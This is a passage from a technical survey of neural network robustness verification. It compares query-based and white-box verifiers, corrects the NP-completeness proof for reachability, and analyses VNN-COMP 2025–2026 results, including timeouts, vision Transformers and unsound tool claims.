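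### Choosing which pixels change

These counts assume that the user has already chosen the pixels. L0-TRE also tries every possible set of t pixels, and with a step of 0.25 it tests 4ᵗ combinations of values for each set:

| Changed pixels | Sets, 28 × 28 image | Altered images | Sets, 224 × 224 image | Altered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 784 | 3,136 | 50,176 | 200,704 |
| 2 | 306,936 | 4.9 million | 1.26 billion | 20 billion |
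| 3 | 80 million | 5.1 billion | 21 trillion | 1.3 quadrillion |

Testing every pair of pixels in one 224 by 224 greyscale photograph requires 20 billion altered images, which would take 1.6 years at 400 images per second. A colour photograph has three values per pixel, which raises the number of altered images to 5 trillion.

For a fixed t, the number of sets of t pixels grows only as a power of the image size, so doubling the number of pixels multiplies the number of triples by about eight. The number of sets grows much faster with t. The experiment on human recognition suggested t = 44, which gives about 10⁷² sets for an MNIST digit, while L0-TRE stopped at pairs.

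### Does the number of neurons matter?

Ruan and colleagues argue that DeepGO's complexity depends on the number of changed inputs, while the complexity of the white-box tools depends on the number of hidden neurons. They conclude that DeepGO can handle networks with millions of neurons, but their tests went no further than a 19-layer network for small images of digits, and they leave large ImageNet models to future work.

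The worst-case number of queries grows as (K/ε)ⁿ, which does not include the number of neurons. But a larger network usually takes longer to answer each query, and its depth and width also affect K. Scaman and Virmaux's grid search found a constant 2.6 times as large for their ten-layer network as for their four-layer one. In a search over eight pixels, that increase would multiply the worst-case number of queries by about 2,000. The product of the layer norms grew nearly 600-fold, so if the verifier had to use it as K, the factor would be about 10²². Depth has no effect on the query count only if K stays fixed, as it does in networks built from orthogonal layers.

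### Testing the NP-completeness proof

Ruan and colleagues support their claim by proving that reachability is NP-complete. An NP-complete problem is both in NP, meaning that a correct guess is quick to check, and NP-hard, meaning that a fast method for it would also give fast methods for many other problems for which no fast method is known.

The hardness half of the proof uses 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false satisfies a formula such as

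(a or b or c) and (not a or b or c).

The proof turns this formula into a network with one input per variable, where a positive input means true and a negative one means false. For each clause, the network adds ReLU(x) for every plain variable and ReLU(−x) for every negated one. The sum is positive exactly when the input satisfies the clause. The output w is the negative of the smallest sum.

As printed, the proof relies on the claim that the formula is satisfiable if and only if w cannot reach 0. This is false because w reaches 0 for every formula, since all the sums are zero when all the inputs are zero. In the example, setting all three inputs to 1 gives sums of 3 and 2, so w = −2 and the formula is satisfiable, but setting them all to −1 makes the first sum 0, so w also reaches 0. The correct condition is that the formula is satisfiable if and only if some input gives a negative w. With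 this correction, the proof of hardness holds.

The corrected version proves the stronger result that the problem is hard even with a loose tolerance, a small Lipschitz constant K and a shallow network. If each input may vary between −1 and 1, the minimum of w is −1 or lower for a satisfiable formula and exactly 0 for an unsatisfiable one. Computing the minimum to within 0.4 would therefore solve 3-SAT. The network has only two hidden layers, and K is at most 3 in L-infinity because each sum has three terms.

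To show that the problem is in NP, Ruan and colleagues propose guessing which inputs have to change and in what order, then running the one-dimensional search on each from last to first. They treat this as a polynomial amount of work, but the searches are nested. If each search takes q queries, n inputs take qⁿ queries rather than n times q.

Searching each input just once would be fast, but it can miss the minimum. Suppose that the margin is

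|x₁ − x₂| + 0.4 − 0.5x₁.

At (0, 0) the margin is 0.4, and changing either pixel alone only raises it. The margin at (1, 1) is −0.1, but searching one pixel at a time from (0, 0), in any order, misses this counterexample.

A simpler argument avoids this difficulty by guessing the input itself, then running the network once to check whether the output is low enough. Because the problem allows a tolerance, the guess can come from a grid, which keeps it short. This works for counterexamples, but no known type of certificate for proving that none exist is always short and quick to check.

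The corrected construction also shows that the number of changed inputs cannot be the whole story. The function

t(x) = 1 − |2x − 1|

rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1, and two ReLUs can compute it. Applying it repeatedly to one pixel gives a sequence of values, and by choosing the pixel we can place these above or below ½ in any pattern. The pixel value 0.2 gives 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8, which can stand for false, false, true. The value 0.3 gives 0.3, 0.6 and 0.8, for false, true, true.

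A single pixel can therefore encode all the variables of a formula, so finding a counterexample is NP-hard even if only one pixel may change, as long as the network can be deep. This is consistent with the query count, because each application of t can double K.

### What slows down white-box verifiers

How hard a network is for a white-box verifier depends on how the network computes its function, as well as on the function itself. Relusplitter, a benchmark in the 2026 verification competition, rewrites a network so that its outputs stay the same but more of its ReLUs are unstable. This makes robustness harder to prove from the weights. A query-based verifier would need the same number of queries for both versions, because it uses only the outputs.

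SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that runs an attack and then computes CROWN bounds without splitting, solved 52 of the benchmark's 120 instances. α,β-CROWN, which does split, solved all 120.

*Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) describes a theoretical result that when interval propagation cannot verify a network, it can verify a close approximation of that network, but constructing the approximation is likely to take exponential effort. The book also reports that verifiers based on enclosures had already handled networks with up to a million neurons and more than thirty layers, so a network's size alone is a poor guide to whether a white-box proof is possible.

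Verification gets harder when the weights can vary too. Tumlin and colleagues report that wide layers with varying weights, or several such layers, greatly increase the dimension of NNV3's star sets, which makes the later linear programs slower to solve.

### Results from the competition

The annual International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) provides the broadest comparison of white-box tools. It had 16 main and 9 additional benchmarks in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*), and 24 main and 6 additional benchmarks in 2026.

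Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the main track's 3,373 instances in 2026, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Many instances were easy, since SuperSimple solved 1,551 without any splitting. Of the 209 that α,β-CROWN did not solve, 190 came from five image benchmarks. The table compares these with VGG-16, the largest image classifier in the competition:

| Networks | Parameters | Average time limit | Proved | Counterexample | Unsolved |
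|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 138 million | 20 min | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| ResNet, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 100 s | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| ResNets, CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 100 s | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Fully connected image networks | 0.6 to 1.1 million | 30 s | 25 | 127 | 28 |
| Convolutional networks trained for certification | – | 6 min | 27 | 11 | 22 |
| Vision Transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 100 s | 123 | 0 | 77 |

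These counts do not show what share of ordinary images is robust. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the ResNet and Transformer benchmarks, removed images that plain CROWN-style bounds could already verify. For the Transformers, it also removed images that a strong attack could make the network misclassify.

VGG-16 has by far the most parameters, yet α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties. Some let a single pixel change and others let all 150,528 input values change. The competition report does not give the size of the changes, which strongly affects how hard a property is to prove. In a benchmark on indoor camera images, α,β-CROWN solved 99 of 100 instances on networks with up to 7.4 million parameters, but the camera moved by distances such as 0.01 mm or turned by angles such as 0.00025 degrees.

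VGG-16 and the ResNets have been in the competition since 2022, and the CIFAR-100 benchmark now includes only two of its original four networks. The competition's newer benchmarks mostly test difficulties other than network size. One of them uses traffic-sign classifiers whose weights or activations can only be +1 or −1. No tool proved any of its 45 properties. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36, and the other nine were left unresolved.

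### When unsolved cases hide the answer

Timeouts affect comparisons between the networks trained for certification. Konstantin Kaulen, who proposed this benchmark, first ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each of six networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. It timed out on 2,994 of the 60,000 runs.

Two of the networks classify CIFAR-10 photographs and differ only in width. The perturbation set lets every pixel change by up to 2/255:

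| Network | Accuracy, unchanged images | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| Wider | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |

Certified accuracy is 66.04% for the standard network and 60.28% for the wider one, but these figures count every image that timed out as not robust. If all of those images are robust, the true figures are 72.62% and 74.61%, so the wider network might only be harder to verify, not less robust.

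On TinyImageNet, the networks' own errors lowered certified accuracy more than timeouts did. The standard network classified only 41.21% of the unchanged images correctly. With changes of at most 1/255, its certified accuracy was 27.81%, and verification timed out on 2.36% of images.

### Transformers

The competition's vision Transformers have two or three layers and three attention heads, and they classify about 60% of unchanged CIFAR-10 images correctly. The α,β-CROWN team replaced the usual layer normalisation with batch normalisation to make the models easier to verify. Even when each pixel could change by at most 1/255, α,β-CROWN proved only 123 of the 200 instances, and the runner-up, Vibecheck, proved 111.

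The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 Transformer instances, but this result needs confirmation. ACT gave ten incorrect results on other benchmarks and solved only 49 of the 200 CIFAR-100 instances. As noted earlier, the Transformer benchmark is also poor at exposing false proofs.

*The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar earlier case, in which a version of Marabou was unsound on the same benchmark. Marabou passed the Transformer's softmax and multiplications to the commercial solver Gurobi, which could report that no counterexample existed where one was expected. The α,β-CROWN team helped discover the error.

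Attention is harder to bound than a ReLU because it multiplies input-dependent quantities together and then applies softmax. This helps explain why vision Transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters left more instances unsolved than ResNets about fifty times their size. α,β-CROWN solved 20 of 21 instances in another benchmark, on generated images of cars, that includes a vision Transformer. But only five inputs vary in that benchmark, and the total also counts instances on convolutional networks.

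The competition's only language task is much smaller. A language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the verifier analyses a classifier that reads 30 of them and has one hidden layer of 128 units. α,β-CROWN solved all 1,080 instances, but the proofs don't cover the language model. Ladner and colleagues cite *ZonoGPT*, a September 2026 paper that works towards verifying large GPT models.

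### A query-based tool in the competition

The 2026 competition also included SobolBox, a tool that treats networks as black boxes. It queries evenly spread inputs and then searches around those with the most extreme outputs. If all the outputs it finds satisfy the property, it can report that the property holds. Its developer acknowledges that these verdicts are unsound, because the true output range may be wider than the observed one.

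Still, SobolBox was often right when few inputs could vary. On a benchmark whose networks have up to 67 million parameters, it gave the correct answer on all 32 instances with two inputs. It was also correct on all 60 instances of an aircraft-taxiing benchmark with four inputs, and it solved 157 of 186 instances on the ACAS Xu networks, which have five. The organisers accepted 204 of its claims that a property holds, and 203 of these concerned networks with at most five inputs.

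On the car-image benchmark, SobolBox answered all 21 instances but got two wrong. Other tools found twelve counterexamples and SobolBox found ten, so the two errors were probably false properties that it reported as true.

### The methods compared

The next table lists the largest cases from the tests described so far, measured by network size or number of changes, whichever limits the method.

| Method | Main limit | Largest case | Guarantee |
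|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz search over chosen pixels (DeepGO, DeepAgn) | Number of pixels and size of K | Eight pixels on a 19-layer digit network | Deterministic if K is valid, otherwise an estimate |
| Search over all sets of pixels (L0-TRE) | Number of sets | All pairs in a 28-by-28 image | Valid upper bound on the safe radius, unproven lower bound |
| Search over transformations (GeoRobust) | Number of parameters of the transformation | Four parameters on a Transformer with 300 million weights | Estimate |
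| Pixel bounds for transformations (Super-DeepG) | Number of parameters and the white-box verifier | One parameter on a seven-layer TinyImageNet network | Deterministic |
| White-box verification of one input (α,β-CROWN) | Unstable units, attention and size of the changes | VGG-16 with 138 million weights, Transformers with 76,000 | Deterministic |
| White-box verification of all inputs | Two linked copies of the network | Digit network with 5,824 hidden neurons | Deterministic |
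| Random sampling (PROVERO, PRoA) | Rarity of failures | ImageNet classifiers such as VGG-16 | Bound on the failure probability, with stated confidence |
| Randomised smoothing | Accuracy on noisy images | ResNet-50 on ImageNet and commercial image services | Every change within an L2 radius, with stated confidence, for the smoothed classifier only |

The gap in network size is widest for vision Transformers. The largest one tested with GeoRobust has about 4,000 times as many weights as the largest in the competition's Transformer benchmark. But GeoRobust varied only four numbers and returned an estimate, while α,β-CROWN let all 3,072 input values change and returned proofs.
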